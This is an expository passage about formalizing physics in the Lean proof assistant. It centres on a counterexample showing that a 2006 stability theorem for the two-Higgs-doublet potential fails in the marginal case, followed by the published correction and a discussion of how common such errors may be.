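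The new proof held up, but Meiburg and colleagues had to tidy it in several places, two of them because relative entropy can be infinite. At one point Hayashi and Yamasaki subtract two relative entropies and cancel terms as if they were finite. This fails if both are infinite, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined. Meiburg and colleagues rearranged the algebra to use only sums.

At another point, the proof starts from "any sequence" of states and repeatedly shrinks the gap between two quantities by a fixed factor. An infinite gap would stay infinite, so the proof must first show that some sequence has a finite gap, which is easy here. The paper also justified the existence of a certain minimum with a condition that turned out to be unnecessary.

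Lean detected the problem with subtraction only because Meiburg and colleagues had chosen their definition carefully. Mathlib often gives undefined expressions a default value; for example, it defines division by zero as zero. If they had followed this custom and set infinite relative entropies to zero, the algebra would have been easier, but the error would have gone unnoticed and the final theorem would have meant something subtly different.

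The proof was still incomplete in October 2025. The formalization assumed a few standard facts without proof, including the data processing inequality (no operation on two states can make them easier to tell apart). Meiburg and colleagues expected to need a few more months. According to Physlib's *Quantum Information in Lean*, they finished in April 2026.

### The merger into Physlib

On 27 February 2026, Tooby-Smith (2026) announced in *PhysLean moving again* that PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo would join to form Physlib. A forum member asked whether two separate libraries would be more modular. Meiburg admitted that they shared no code, but he attributed Mathlib's success to its tight integration and worried about the many small physics projects with duplicate or incompatible definitions. The new name remains a source of confusion because *Lean4Physics* (2025) had already used PhysLib for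 an unrelated library.

The merger took place in March. The two halves still share little code.

### Research results in Lean before March 2026

Most of the physics in proof assistants at this point came from textbooks. The clearest exceptions in Lean were these:

| Result | Original research | Formalization |
|---|---|---|
| General solution of the anomaly equations for a theory with a single U(1) force, the simplest kind of gauge force | 2019 and 2020 | HepLean, 2024 |
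| Solutions for the Standard Model with three extra neutrinos and an extra U(1) force | 2020 | HepLean, 2024 |
| The same for the Minimal Supersymmetric Standard Model | 2022 | HepLean, 2024 |
| Lohitsiri and Tong's theorem on the gravitational equation | 2020 | HepLean, 2024, assuming Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes |
| Generalized quantum Stein's lemma | 2024 | Lean-QuantumInfo, October 2025, assuming some standard facts until April 2026 |

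Meiburg and colleagues presented their work on a recent result as a departure from the usual textbook theorems. That is a little unfair to HepLean, though Stein's lemma was much harder to formalize. Outside Lean, Stannett, Németi and four colleagues had published an Isabelle proof in 2023 that no observer can travel faster than light in an axiomatic theory of relativity. Another group had used Rocq to verify an implementation of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm, but the algorithm was long established.

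The table draws on only six research papers. Tooby-Smith had co-written three of them, so he already knew those arguments well when he formalized them in Lean. Hayashi and Yamasaki had written their paper to replace a proof that had famously failed, and they discussed it with the people formalizing it. Hardly anyone had yet tried to formalize an older paper that the field trusted and that other people had written.

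## March 2026: the formalization and the counterexample

Tooby-Smith chose the 2006 paper because he expected it to be easy to formalize. The potential of the two-Higgs-doublet model had been first on HepLean's list of next goals since 2024, and a library that contained the potential would also need a test for its stability. Adding the standard test to Physlib looked routine, and he assumed that the theorem was correct. He worked without extensive use of AI and formalized the first half of the argument in Lean without any surprises.

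### From doublets to directions

Tooby-Smith first defined a pair of Higgs doublets, the general potential with its 14 parameters, and the Gram matrix, a 2 × 2 table of the inner products of the doublets with themselves and with each other. The Gram vector expresses the information in this matrix as four real numbers. The *Documentation Verification Report*, an automatically generated index of the library, lists two definitions and 33 theorems for the Gram matrix and Gram vector.

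Many of the 33 are small facts, such as K0 ≥ 0. The upper limit on K1, K2 and K3 comes from the determinant of the Gram matrix, |Φ1|²|Φ2|² − |Φ1†Φ2|², which is never negative and equals a quarter of K0² − K1² − K2² − K3². Two other theorems, from the appendix of the 2006 paper, took more work. They match Gram vectors to pairs of doublets up to gauge symmetry, and the Lean proof of the gauge part is much like the proof by hand.

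Next, Tooby-Smith had to convert the usual parameters of the potential into the ξ and η of the 2006 paper. The conversion is a list of small formulas, such as

η00 = (λ1 + λ2 + 2λ3)/8,

η1 = Re(λ6 + λ7)/4,

η11 = (λ4 + Re λ5)/4.

It is easy to lose a factor of 2 in a list like this. In Lean, such a slip would soon show up, because a later lemma states that the expression in K, ξ and η equals the original potential for every pair of doublets. Nobody could prove that lemma if an entry were wrong. Other proofs at this stage are very short. Tooby-Smith proved that η is symmetric with the single line `fin_cases μ <;> fin_cases ν <;> simp [η]`, which makes Lean split the claim into 16 cases and simplify each one.

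He could now restate stability. The definition requires one number c with c ≤ V for every pair of doublets. Lean accepted a proof that this is equivalent to having one c for all allowed Gram vectors, and then that it is equivalent to having one c ≤ 0 such that

c ≤ K0 J2(k) + K0² J4(k)

for every K0 > 0 and every k in the ball. The requirement c ≤ 0 takes care of the case K0 = 0. There V is zero, so no positive number could be a lower bound.

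### Where the argument stopped

The next step in the 2006 paper replaces this statement with condition C, which does not involve c or K0. This would greatly simplify the problem, leaving only the three components of k and no bound to find. The claim is an "if and only if", so Lean requires a proof in each direction.

Lean accepted the proof that every stable potential meets condition C. Tooby-Smith split the proof into two lemmas: for a stable potential, J4 is never negative, and J2 is not negative wherever J4 is zero.

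The argument fails in the converse. To prove in Lean that some c exists, one must supply a specific number before introducing any direction k, then prove that the number works. If J2 is negative and J4 is positive in the direction k, the lowest value of V along it is −J2(k)²/(4J4(k)). This is a valid bound for that direction, but it depends on k, so it cannot serve as c.

For strongly stable potentials, one can take the worst of these bounds over the whole ball. But J2²/(4J4) divides by zero wherever J4 vanishes, so in the marginal case there may be no worst bound. The one-sentence proof by Maniatis and colleagues does not address this problem, but anyone writing the proof in Lean has to supply a number at this point.

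None of this shows that the theorem is false, because a better argument might still have supplied the number. To disprove the theorem, Tooby-Smith needed a potential that meets condition C but has no lower bound.

### The counterexample

His potential has the parameters m11² = m22² = 0, m12² = i, λ1 = λ2 = λ3 = λ4 = λ5 = 2 and λ6 = λ7 = −2. The only quadratic term is −m12²Φ1†Φ2 plus its complex conjugate, which for m12² = i comes to 2 Im(Φ1†Φ2). The quartic terms combine into a perfect square, (|Φ1|² + |Φ2|² − 2 Re(Φ1†Φ2))². The expression inside the brackets is the squared length of Φ1 − Φ2, so the potential is

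V = 2 Im(Φ1†Φ2) + ‖Φ1 − Φ2‖⁴.

Tooby-Smith expected many readers to think this potential is stable. The quartic term is never negative, and it vanishes only if the two doublets are equal. In that case Φ1†Φ2 is a real number, so the quadratic term vanishes too. The quartic term therefore seems to offset the quadratic term wherever the quadratic term could make the potential unstable.

To see that V has no lower bound, let x be a real number and take

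Φ1 = (x, 0), Φ2 = (x − i, 0).

The difference between the doublets is (i, 0), which has length 1, so the quartic term is 1 for every x. The inner product is x(x − i) = x² − ix, and twice its imaginary part is −2x. Therefore V = 1 − 2x. At x = 1,000 the potential is −1,999, and it keeps falling as x grows.

The potential V has a valley along Φ1 = Φ2, whose floor stays at height zero at any distance from the origin. A sideways step of length 1 from the floor adds the same quartic energy everywhere, but it lowers the quadratic energy by an amount that grows with distance from the origin, so far enough out the step always lowers V.

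Why does a check along each direction miss this? Along a fixed direction, both doublets grow by the same factor, so their difference grows as well and the quartic term eventually wins. Take the directions k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0), in which the doublets have equal lengths and differ only by a phase θ. In terms of the Gram vector the potential is V = K2 + (K0 − K1)², which means that

J2 = k2 and J4 = (1 − k1)².

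Along these directions, then,

V = −K0 sin θ + K0²(1 − cos θ)².

For θ between 0 and π, this is an upward-opening parabola in K0. Its minimum is at K0 = sin θ/(2(1 − cos θ)²), where V = −sin²θ/(4(1 − cos θ)²) = −cot²(θ/2)/4, because sin θ/(1 − cos θ) = cot(θ/2).

| θ | K0 at the lowest point | Lowest value of V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | about −0.84 |
| 0.1 | about 2,000 | about −100 |
| 0.01 | about 2,000,000 | about −10,000 |
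| 0 | none, since V is zero throughout | 0 |

Every direction has a lower bound, but the bounds fall without limit as θ approaches zero. At θ = 0, V is zero for every K0. The potential meets condition C because J4 is a square, so it is never negative, and it vanishes only if k1 = 1. In a ball of radius 1 this forces k2 = 0, and so J2 = 0. The remark in the 2006 paper about V at large K0 is also true of this potential, since V eventually becomes non-negative in every direction as K0 grows. But the K0 required grows without limit as θ approaches zero, so no single K0 is large enough for all directions.

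This is largely due to the shape of the ball. J4 depends only on k1, and it vanishes on the plane k1 = 1, which touches the ball at the single point (1, 0, 0). At a small angle θ from that point, the surface of the ball is only about θ²/2 from the plane, and J4 is the square of this distance, about θ⁴/4. J2 is about −θ, so the lowest value of V, −J2²/(4J4), is about −1/θ², which has no lower limit as θ approaches 0. If J4 had grown like θ² along the surface, the ratio would have stayed finite and the potential would have had a lower bound.

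For the formal proof, Tooby-Smith had to refute the statement that some number c satisfies c ≤ V for all doublets. He took an arbitrary c and constructed doublets at which V = −(|c| + 1), which is less than c. His doublets involve trigonometric functions of a number that depends on c. The straight line above gives the same value more simply, at x = |c|/2 + 1.

### What the 2006 recipe gives

Tooby-Smith did not run the potential through Theorem 1, the recipe that reduces condition C to at most ten numbers. The calculation is short. From the conversion formulas, η00 = 1, the vector η is (−1, 0, 0), and the matrix E is already diagonal with eigenvalues 1, 0 and 0. The quadratic part has ξ0 = 0 and ξ = (0, 1, 0). Hence

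f(u) = u + 1 − 1/(1 − u),

f′(u) = 1 − 1/(1 − u)².

The derivative is zero at u = 0 and u = 2, so both values belong to I. The eigenvalue 0 is already included, and the eigenvalue 1 is excluded because f is infinite there, so I = {0, 2}.

The value of J4 is f(2) = 4 at the far side of the ball, where k1 = −1, and f(0) = 0 at (1, 0, 0). No value is negative and one is zero, so stability depends on the quadratic part. All the products ξaηa vanish, so g(0) = 0. Because u = 0 is an eigenvalue, the recipe also subtracts |ξ⊥|√f′(0), which is zero because |ξ⊥| = 1 and f′(0) = 0. The result is zero, so Theorem 1 classifies the potential as marginally stable.

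One might hope to save the theorem by changing this verdict to "unstable". But consider

V = ‖Φ1 − Φ2‖⁴ − 2‖Φ1 − Φ2‖².

If s is the squared length of Φ1 − Φ2, this potential is s² − 2s, which never falls below −1. The quartic part is unchanged, so f and I are too. The quadratic part now has ξ0 = −2 and ξ = (2, 0, 0), which again gives g(0) = 0. The recipe produces the same numbers for a potential with a lower bound and for one without, so no single verdict based on them would be right for both.

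The two potentials do differ in |ξ⊥|, which is 1 for the counterexample and 0 for the stable potential. This quantity measures how steeply J2 changes as k moves sideways from the point where J4 vanishes. That information is needed here, but the recipe multiplies |ξ⊥| by zero after calculating it.

### A criterion that works

Tooby-Smith also proved a replacement for condition C. A potential is stable if and only if there is a number c ≥ 0 such that, in every direction k,

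- J4(k) ≥ 0, and
- if J2(k) < 0, then J2(k)² ≤ 4c J4(k).

The proof relies on completing the square. Wherever J4 is not zero,

V = J4 (K0 + J2/(2J4))² − J2²/(4J4).

Suppose first that the criterion holds for some c. In a direction with J2 ≥ 0, both terms of K0J2 + K0²J4 are non-negative, so V ≥ 0. In a direction with J2 < 0, J2² is positive, so the inequality implies that J4 is positive too. The squared bracket is then at least zero, so V ≥ −J2²/(4J4) ≥ −c. The same lower bound, −c, therefore holds in every direction.

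For the converse, suppose that V is stable. Its lower bound cannot be positive, since V = 0 when the fields are zero, so we can write it as −c with c ≥ 0. A stable potential meets condition C, so J4 is never negative, and J4 is positive wherever J2 is negative. In a direction where J2 is negative, K0 = −J2/(2J4) is positive, and the fields can reach this value. There the bracket is zero and V = −J2²/(4J4). Because V is never below −c, J2² ≤ 4cJ4, which completes the proof.

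The smallest c that satisfies the criterion gives the depth of the potential. For the stable potential s² − 2s, J2 = −2(1 − k1) and J4 = (1 − k1)², so J2² = 4J4 in every direction. The criterion therefore holds with c = 1, and the minimum of the potential is −1. For the counterexample, c would have to be at least cot²(θ/2)/4 for every small θ, but this bound grows without limit as θ approaches 0, so no c works.

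Condition C differs from this criterion only in the order of its quantifiers. If c may depend on the direction k, we can satisfy the inequality whenever J4 is positive by picking a large enough c. If J4 is zero, no c works unless J2 ≥ 0. Condition C therefore amounts to requiring that for every k there exists a c, while stability requires a single c that works for every k. Confusing the two is the same mistake as with the endless list of parabolas.

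The table compares the tests by what a person has to check.

| Test | What it requires | Relation to stability |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | One c for all eight real components of the doublets | Is stability |
| Gram vector | One c for all allowed K0, K1, K2, K3 | Equivalent |
| Size and direction | One c for all K0 > 0 and all k in the ball | Equivalent |
| New criterion | One c for all k in the ball | Equivalent |
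| Condition C | A sign check for each k in the ball, without any c | Necessary only |

The new criterion eliminates K0 but keeps c, so it is harder to use than condition C would have been. In practice it is needed only for marginal potentials, since the older tests settle every other case.

Marginal potentials lie on a thin boundary in parameter space. Adding a term δ(|Φ1|² + |Φ2|²) to the counterexample, where δ is a small number, changes J2 to k2 + δ. For any positive δ below 1, the potential is weakly stable, and the smallest c is (1 − δ²)²/(16δ²). The lowest value of V is about −6 for δ = 0.1 and about −625 for δ = 0.01. For any negative δ, the potential fails condition C. The 2006 recipe gives the wrong answer only at δ = 0.

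In the March paper, Tooby-Smith called it an open question whether anyone could simplify the criterion further and invited readers to try. There must be a version without the phrases "for every" and "there exists", because the logician Alfred Tarski proved that any condition built from real polynomials with these phrases has an equivalent form without them. That version would be a finite set of equations and inequalities in the 14 parameters that determines whether a potential is stable, but it may be too long for a physicist to want to use.

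### What Lean checked and what people inferred

The central formal result has no name that a physicist would recognize, but in the notation used here it is

∃ P, P is not stable ∧ ∀ k in the ball, 0 ≤ J4(k) ∧ (J4(k) = 0 → 0 ≤ J2(k)).

In words, there is a set of parameters P whose potential is unstable even though, in every direction, J4 is not negative, and J2 is not negative where J4 is zero. This condition on J4 and J2 is equivalent to condition C, which the 2006 paper states as "J4 is positive, or J4 is zero and J2 is not negative". The equivalence is easy to check, but a person has to do it, because nothing in Lean connects the formal statement to a printed paper.

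| Claim | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| Every stable potential meets condition C | Lean |
| The counterexample meets condition C | Lean |
| The counterexample is unstable | Lean |
| The new criterion is equivalent to stability | Lean |
| The formal definitions match the physics and the 2006 paper | People, by comparing them |
| Theorem 1 is false as well | People, because it restates condition C |

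Tooby-Smith did not formalize Theorem 1, which he thought would add little. He would have had to define the functions f and g, the set I and all the special cases for eigenvalues just to refute the theorem, whereas the argument by hand is very short. Theorem 1 is used to calculate whether condition C holds, so if condition C does not guarantee stability, neither does Theorem 1. Applying Theorem 1 to the counterexample confirms this.

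Strictly speaking, Lean checked only that condition C is not sufficient, and a person concluded from this that Theorem 1 is false. Nobody seems to have contested that inference. The journal received the *Correction* from Maniatis, von Manteuffel and their colleagues on 16 April 2026, weeks after Tooby-Smith's report.

The formalization also omitted much of the 2006 paper, including its search for the vacuum and its supersymmetric example. Tooby-Smith suggested further work on the discrete symmetries of the potential and on models with an additional Higgs field that the weak force does not affect.

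### The claim to be first

Whether this was the first non-trivial error that formalization had exposed in a physics paper, as Tooby-Smith believed, depends on what counts as non-trivial.

Earlier work in Lean had exposed smaller faults. Josephson's group had to add mathematical constraints that the original papers on gas adsorption did not state. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati had to repair steps in the new proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. Both published results held after these changes. The error in the Higgs paper is more serious because an unstable potential passes its stability test, so the earlier cases do not count against the claim.

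An older case involving the proof assistant Isabelle is harder to dismiss. In 1999 Jens Eisert, Martin Wilkens and Maciej Lewenstein published a quantum version of the prisoner's dilemma in *Physical Review Letters*. Two players, Alice and Bob, each act on one of two entangled quantum bits, and a measurement then determines their payoffs. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

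The letter includes an unfair version of the game, in which Alice can make quantum moves but Bob can only choose an angle θ between 0 (cooperate) and π (defect). According to the letter, Alice has a "miracle move" that earns her at least 3 whatever Bob does. In 2019 Anthony Bordg and Yijun He, who were formalizing quantum computing in Isabelle, pointed out that this is false. Working through the game gives Alice a payoff of 3 − 2 sin θ from the miracle move, which is 3 if Bob cooperates or defects but drops to 1 if he chooses θ = π/2. Bordg, He and Hanna Lachnitt later described the finding as an outcome of their formalization project.

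That looks like a non-trivial error in a physics paper, and it came to light seven years before the one in the Higgs paper. But the error was in one of the letter's examples and did not affect the quantum game itself. It is safer to narrow Tooby-Smith's claim and say that his seems to be the first case where formalization has overturned a physics paper's main theorem.

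## April to July 2026: the correction and its effect on other work

The first version of Tooby-Smith's paper, dated 10 March 2026, describes the error in broad terms, saying that condition C is not sufficient for stability and that the main theorem of 2006 is therefore false. In April Tooby-Smith released a second version that confines the error to the marginal case, in which J4 and J2 are both zero in some direction. Theorem 1 correctly determines stability for every other potential. He also added thanks to the physicists who wrote the 2006 paper and to Igor Ivanov, a physicist who had written in 2007 and 2008 about the link between this form of the potential and the geometry of special relativity.

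In the March version, Tooby-Smith expected little effect on later results because many authors consider only the quartic part of the potential when they discuss stability. In the April version, he added a second reason, that marginal potentials lie on a boundary in parameter space, and warned that testing a potential only along rays can fail.

The *European Physical Journal C* received the *Correction* on 16 April, about five weeks after the March paper, accepted it on 15 June and published it online on 6 July. In their revised paper, Maniatis and colleagues rewrote the argument for stability but left much of the 2006 text alone, including an introduction that still describes the Higgs boson as undiscovered. A footnote thanks Tooby-Smith for pointing out "a missing condition". That sounds milder than his own statement that the error invalidates their main theorem, but both descriptions are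 fair, because the theorem was false as printed and adding one condition makes it true.

### Five cases

The revised paper replaces the one-sentence proof with a list of cases, and every potential belongs to exactly one of them:

| Case | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | J4 < 0 in some direction | Unstable |
| (b.1) | J4 is never negative, but J4 = 0 and J2 < 0 in some direction | Unstable |
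| (b.2) | J4 > 0 in every direction | Stable in the strong sense |
| (b.3) | J4 is never negative and is zero somewhere, and J2 > 0 wherever J4 = 0 | Stable in the weak sense |
| (b.4) | J4 is never negative, J2 ≥ 0 wherever J4 = 0, and both are zero in some direction | Stable only if a further bound holds |

Cases (b.2), (b.3) and (b.4) together make up condition C. In 2006 the authors counted all three as stable.

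They now prove stability in cases (b.2) and (b.3) from the compactness of the ball, meaning it is bounded and includes its surface. On a set that is not compact, a continuous function can be positive everywhere yet get arbitrarily close to 0, as f(x) = x does for x strictly between 0 and 1. Because the ball is compact, if J4 is positive everywhere on it, J4 stays above some positive number, which proves the strong case.

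The weak case takes more work. One example is the potential V = |Φ1|⁴ + m|Φ2|² with m > 0. Its quartic part vanishes in the direction Φ1 = 0, where J2 = m. The proof cuts the ball where J2 is half this value. In this example the cut is the disc k3 = 0, where the doublets have equal lengths. On one side of the disc |Φ2|² makes up at least half of K0, so V ≥ mK0/2. On the other side |Φ1|² makes up at least half of K0, so V ≥ K0²/4. Every pair of doublets satisfies at least one of these bounds.

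For other potentials, the proof makes the cut at half the lowest value that J2 takes among the directions with J4 = 0.

### Rays and other paths

For large K0, the lower bounds on V in these proofs rise with K0, whatever the direction. V therefore rises without limit along every path to infinity, even one that keeps changing direction. Maniatis and colleagues state explicitly in the revised paper that V rises without limit along every path to infinity if and only if it is stable in the strong or weak sense.

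This result also makes the warning about rays more precise. If V rises without limit along every ray, then in every direction either J4 is positive, or J4 is zero and J2 is positive. This is strong or weak stability, so no further check is needed. Checking only that V has a lower bound along every ray is not enough, because V may stay at zero along one of them.

The counterexample has such a ray in the direction (1, 0, 0). Its potential falls without limit along the path Φ1 = (x, 0), Φ2 = (x − i, 0), where the direction is

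k = (2x², −2x, −1)/(2x² + 1).

As x grows, k approaches (1, 0, 0) but never reaches it. Along any fixed direction, V would eventually start to increase, but on this path the direction changes before that happens.

### The missing bound

In case (b.4), the revised paper requires a constant C > 0 such that

J2² ≤ C J4

in every direction in which J2 is negative and J4 is positive.

This agrees with the criterion that Tooby-Smith had proved in Lean, which requires J2² ≤ 4cJ4 wherever J2 is negative. In case (b.4), J4 is positive in all those directions, so the two inequalities apply to the same ones, and they match if C = 4c. (If c = 0 works, J2 is never negative, and any C will do.)

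The two papers differ only in how they organize the result. Tooby-Smith's criterion covers all potentials at once, whereas the correction to the 2006 paper requires the bound only after dealing with the four easier cases. Lean did not check the correction's new proofs, but it did check a condition equivalent to the one the correction added.

Maniatis and colleagues also give a compact version that covers every case. V is stable if and only if, for all k in the ball, either J4 and J2 are both non-negative or J2² ≤ CJ4, "with a constant C > 0 independent of k". A constant introduced after "for all k" could normally vary with k, and only the words "independent of k" rule this out.

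A marginal potential can violate the bound only if J4 and J2 both vanish at the same point on the surface of the ball. Suppose instead that they both vanish at a point p strictly inside it. J4 is never negative, so p is a minimum of J4. Along any line through p, J4 either stays at zero or grows as the square of the distance from p.

J2 changes linearly, so if it changed along a line on which J4 stays at zero, it would be negative on one side of p, and the potential would belong to case (b.1). J2 therefore depends only on the directions in which J4 grows. In those directions J4 grows as the square of the distance, at a rate that has a positive minimum, and J2² grows no faster than the square of the distance. One constant C thus works for the whole ball, and the potential is stable.

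The two doublets are parallel at every point on the surface. If J4 and J2 both vanish at such a point, the potential can be stable or unstable. Both vanish at (1, 0, 0) for the unstable counterexample and for the stable potential ‖Φ1 − Φ2‖⁴ − 2‖Φ1 − Φ2‖².

### Theorem 1 after the repair

Theorem 1 still classifies potentials as strongly stable, weakly stable or unstable, but its equality clause now puts a potential only in "the marginal case". The theorem "alone" does not settle that case, so the reader has to go back and check the bound. "Marginal stability" now refers only to potentials that pass this check.

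The clause about potentials with no quartic part was already correct and did not need to change.

A drawback of the repair is that the new bound again refers to infinitely many directions, and the revised paper does not reduce it to a finite list. The paper also keeps the old statement that the theorem gives a complete characterisation of stability, which is true only if the bound counts as part of the theorem.

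### Effects on the rest of the 2006 paper

The search for the vacuum now covers only potentials that are stable in the strong or weak sense. This ensures that V is negative at every stationary point other than zero field, as the ranking of those points requires. V has no slope along the ray through such a point, so J2 + 2K0J4 = 0 and V = −K0²J4. This is negative unless J4 is zero. If J4 is zero then J2 is zero as well, which strong and weak stability both exclude.

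That can fail in the marginal case even if the potential is stable. For V = |Φ1|⁴, every point with Φ1 = 0 is stationary and has V = 0, no matter how large Φ2 is. The restriction takes little away from the result, since the original argument already assumed weak stability at this step.

Because of its D-flat directions, the Minimal Supersymmetric Standard Model is always one equation away from the marginal case. The paper's condition for stability is

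|m3²| < |μ|² + ½(m²H1 + m²H2),

where all the symbols stand for mass parameters of the model. The inequality is strict, so it follows from the clause on weak stability and does not need the faulty one. One of the paper's figures uses a standard set of benchmark values, for which the left side is 15,341 and the right side about 77,500, in units of GeV². This potential is far from the boundary.

If the two sides are equal, the model is marginal but still stable. The missing bound then holds with C = 8ξ3²/(g² + g′²), where g and g′ are the strengths of the two electroweak forces.

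### Effects on later work

The error does not affect analyses that use only the quartic part. If J2 is zero in every direction, the missing bound becomes 0 ≤ CJ4, which condition C already guarantees. Analyses that keep the quadratic part but require J4 > 0 in every direction are also unaffected, because this is the strong case.

Random parameter scans should be safe too. In these studies, a computer draws many sets of parameters and discards those that give unstable potentials. A potential with a quartic part is marginal only if the lowest value of J4 is exactly zero and J2 is also exactly zero in a direction where J4 reaches that value. A random draw almost never satisfies even one of these conditions.

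Scans can still include potentials close to an unstable marginal one. With a small positive term δ(|Φ1|² + |Φ2|²) added, the counterexample is weakly stable, and both versions of Theorem 1 give that result. But the minimum is far from the origin, at K0 ≈ 125 for δ = 0.1 and K0 ≈ 125,000 for δ = 0.01, and a numerical search that stops at a smaller K0 would miss it. Correcting the theorem does not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the potential itself.

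The risk is greater if a symmetry, or a physicist's choice to set some couplings to zero, makes J4 exactly zero, because the error then requires only one coincidence instead of two. Anyone who called such a model stable because of the equality clause should check the bound. Tooby-Smith's expectation of a small impact still looks right, because the error requires exact equalities and the best-known model with built-in flat directions passes the check.

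### Three or more doublets

Maniatis and Nachtmann made the false claim for three doublets in 2014, in *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general three-Higgs-doublet model*, and again for n doublets in 2015. The *Correction* concerns the two-doublet paper, whose appendix on n doublets describes the allowed field values but gives no test for stability.

A small change to Tooby-Smith's potential shows that the claim is false for three doublets as well:

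V = 2 Im(Φ1†Φ2) + ‖Φ1 − Φ2‖⁴ + |Φ3|⁴.

The quartic part is never negative. It vanishes only if Φ3 = 0 and Φ1 = Φ2, and then the quadratic part vanishes too, so the potential meets condition C. Setting Φ3 = 0 gives the original counterexample, so the potential has no lower bound. Adding |Φ4|⁴, and a matching term for each further doublet, gives a counterexample for any larger number of doublets.

The two examples that Maniatis and Nachtmann use throughout the three-doublet paper do not depend on the faulty clause. In the first,

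V = −μ²|Φ3|² + λ(|Φ1|² + |Φ2|² + |Φ3|²)²,

with λ > 0, so J4 has the same positive value in every direction and the potential is strongly stable. The second is

V = m1²|Φ1|² + m2²|Φ2|² − μ²|Φ3|² + λ|Φ3|⁴,

with m1², m2² and λ all positive. Here J4 vanishes only if Φ3 = 0, and J2 is positive in all those directions, so the potential is weakly stable.

The corrected condition also applies to models with more than two Higgs doublets. The new proofs for two doublets use only the fact that the ball of allowed directions is compact. With three doublets, k has eight components instead of three and must also satisfy a cubic equation, but the allowed directions still form a compact set. A marginal potential with any number of doublets is therefore stable if and only if a single constant C satisfies J2² ≤ CJ4 in every allowed direction where J2 is negative.

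## How many physics papers contain such errors?

The false clause about marginal potentials appeared in at least three papers, including the two by Maniatis and Nachtmann. Tooby-Smith suspects that such errors extend well beyond these papers. The 2006 paper was one of the first physics research papers that anyone had tried to formalize, and he chose it because he expected the work to be easy and the theorem to be correct. He writes that one could therefore make the "worrying extrapolation" that the literature contains many such errors, but he does not estimate how many.

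Any number would depend on what counts as an error. A false theorem has a counterexample, as the 2006 theorem does. A gap is a missing or faulty step in the proof of a true result. A misprint leaves both the result and the argument intact. Gaps and misprints are probably much more common than false theorems, so a count of all three would be a poor measure of how often physicists rely on false results.

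### One paper, or one of the first

Tooby-Smith accurately described the Higgs paper as "one of the first" physics papers he had analysed in this way, although press coverage wrongly called it the first. When he presented HepLean in 2024, the library already contained results from five research papers on anomaly cancellation, two of them by other physicists.

The difference matters because an error in the first paper checked would seem to show that errors are everywhere. Even then, one paper would only loosely constrain how common they are. Suppose a fraction p of all papers contain a false theorem and someone checks a few at random. A 95% exact interval for p excludes values that make the observed number of errors too unlikely. It excludes a low value of p if the chance of seeing at least that many errors is below 2.5%, and a high value if the chance of seeing at most that many is below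 2.5%.

With one error in one paper, the chance of the observed result equals the error rate p, so the interval excludes only rates below 2.5%. With one error in ten papers, the interval runs from about 0.25% to about 45%. The chance of at least one error is 2.5% at the lower limit, and the chance of at most one is 2.5% at the upper limit.

| Errors | Papers | What the count covers | 95% interval for the error rate |
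|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The Higgs paper alone | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 | 7 | Also the five anomaly papers and the new proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma | 0.4% to 58% |
| 2 | 8 | Also the letter on the quantum prisoner's dilemma | 3% to 65% |
| 1 | 10 | Hypothetical | 0.3% to 45% |
| 1 | 100 | Hypothetical | 0.03% to 5.4% |

The count of two in eight is generous because it treats the false "miracle move" as equal to a false main theorem. Leaving it out lowers the bottom of the interval from 3% to 0.4%, so one decision about what counts as an error changes that bound by a factor of almost ten. If the Higgs theorem had been true, finding no errors in one paper would have given an interval from 0 to 97.5%, which is no more informative.

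All of these intervals assume a random sample, but nobody chose these papers at random. Tooby-Smith had co-written three of them. Errors are also more likely to be reported than correct results. If the 2006 theorem had been true, Physlib would have gained a few more lemmas and Tooby-Smith would have had no error to report. An unbiased estimate would require someone to pick, say, a hundred papers at random, decide beforehand what counts as an error, and report the papers without errors as well as those with them.

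### Was the Higgs paper a safe choice?

Tooby-Smith argues that the way he chose the paper makes the result more worrying. If a false theorem can go unnoticed for twenty years in a mathematical and widely read paper, errors should be more common in papers with looser arguments and fewer readers.

Choosing a mathematical paper may have lowered the chance of careless mistakes, such as slips in algebra, but raised the chance of a false theorem, because mathematical papers make more claims that a single counterexample can refute. For example, the statement that a condition is necessary and sufficient is false if one potential on a boundary behaves differently from the rest. A paper comparing a model with collider data rarely needs such a strict claim, and is more likely to go wrong through a bad approximation or a wrong input.

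Errors also differ in severity, which further complicates the extrapolation. The 2006 theorem was false but had few consequences, and a thousand errors like it would do less damage than a handful in results that other calculations depend on. Some physicists avoid the case where the quartic part of the potential is zero. Jurčiukonis, Lavoura and Milagre (2026), in *Assessing boundedness from below in the Z2 × Z2-symmetric three-Higgs-doublet model*, require it to be strictly positive, and explain in a footnote that allowing zero means checking the quadratic part too, which "may be tricky". Their condition rejects some stable potentials, but they adopt it knowingly, so it should not be counted as an error.

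### A missing phase

Physicists who work on Higgs stability have been correcting one another for years without a proof assistant, so there are a few more cases to compare with Tooby-Smith's. One concerns the same two-doublet model. Kannike (2016) gave stability conditions for potentials with real couplings, along with a Mathematica notebook containing them. Kannike's *Erratum* (2018) added a condition he had missed.

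The mistake concerned the phase of the inner product Φ1†Φ2. For parallel doublets, Kannike had assumed that he needed to check only phases for which this number is real. A small example shows why that is not enough:

V = |Φ1|⁴ + |Φ2|⁴ + 3 Re[(Φ1†Φ2)²].

If both doublets have length 1 and Φ2 = ±Φ1, the inner product is ±1 and V = 5. But if Φ2 = iΦ1, the inner product is i, its square is −1, and V = 2 − 3 = −1. Multiplying both doublets by s multiplies V by s⁴, so the potential has no lower bound, which someone who tried only real inner products would not see.

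As in the 2006 theorem, the faulty test was too weak, but the mistake was potentially more harmful. Here the quartic part itself is negative in some direction and stays negative when the couplings change slightly, so the error can affect a whole region of parameter space instead of a thin boundary. The damage seems to have been limited, since the two figures in which Kannike had plotted allowed parameters for this model did not change.

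Kannike alone wrote the correction, which the journal received on 29 March 2018 and published on 3 May. He does not explain how he noticed the mistake.

### Three doublets and a missing corner

Ivanov and Vazão (2020) made a more systematic check in *Yet another lesson on the stability conditions in multi-Higgs potentials*. They looked at a popular three-doublet model with A4 symmetry, which means that its potential stays the same if one flips the sign of any doublet or permutes the three cyclically. They collected stability conditions from five earlier papers on the model and compared them with their own derivation. In many cases they could not tell from the wording whether the conditions were meant to be necessary, sufficient or both. They had to assume a misprint in one formula before they could compare it.

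For a quick test they set one coupling to zero, which leaves the quartic part

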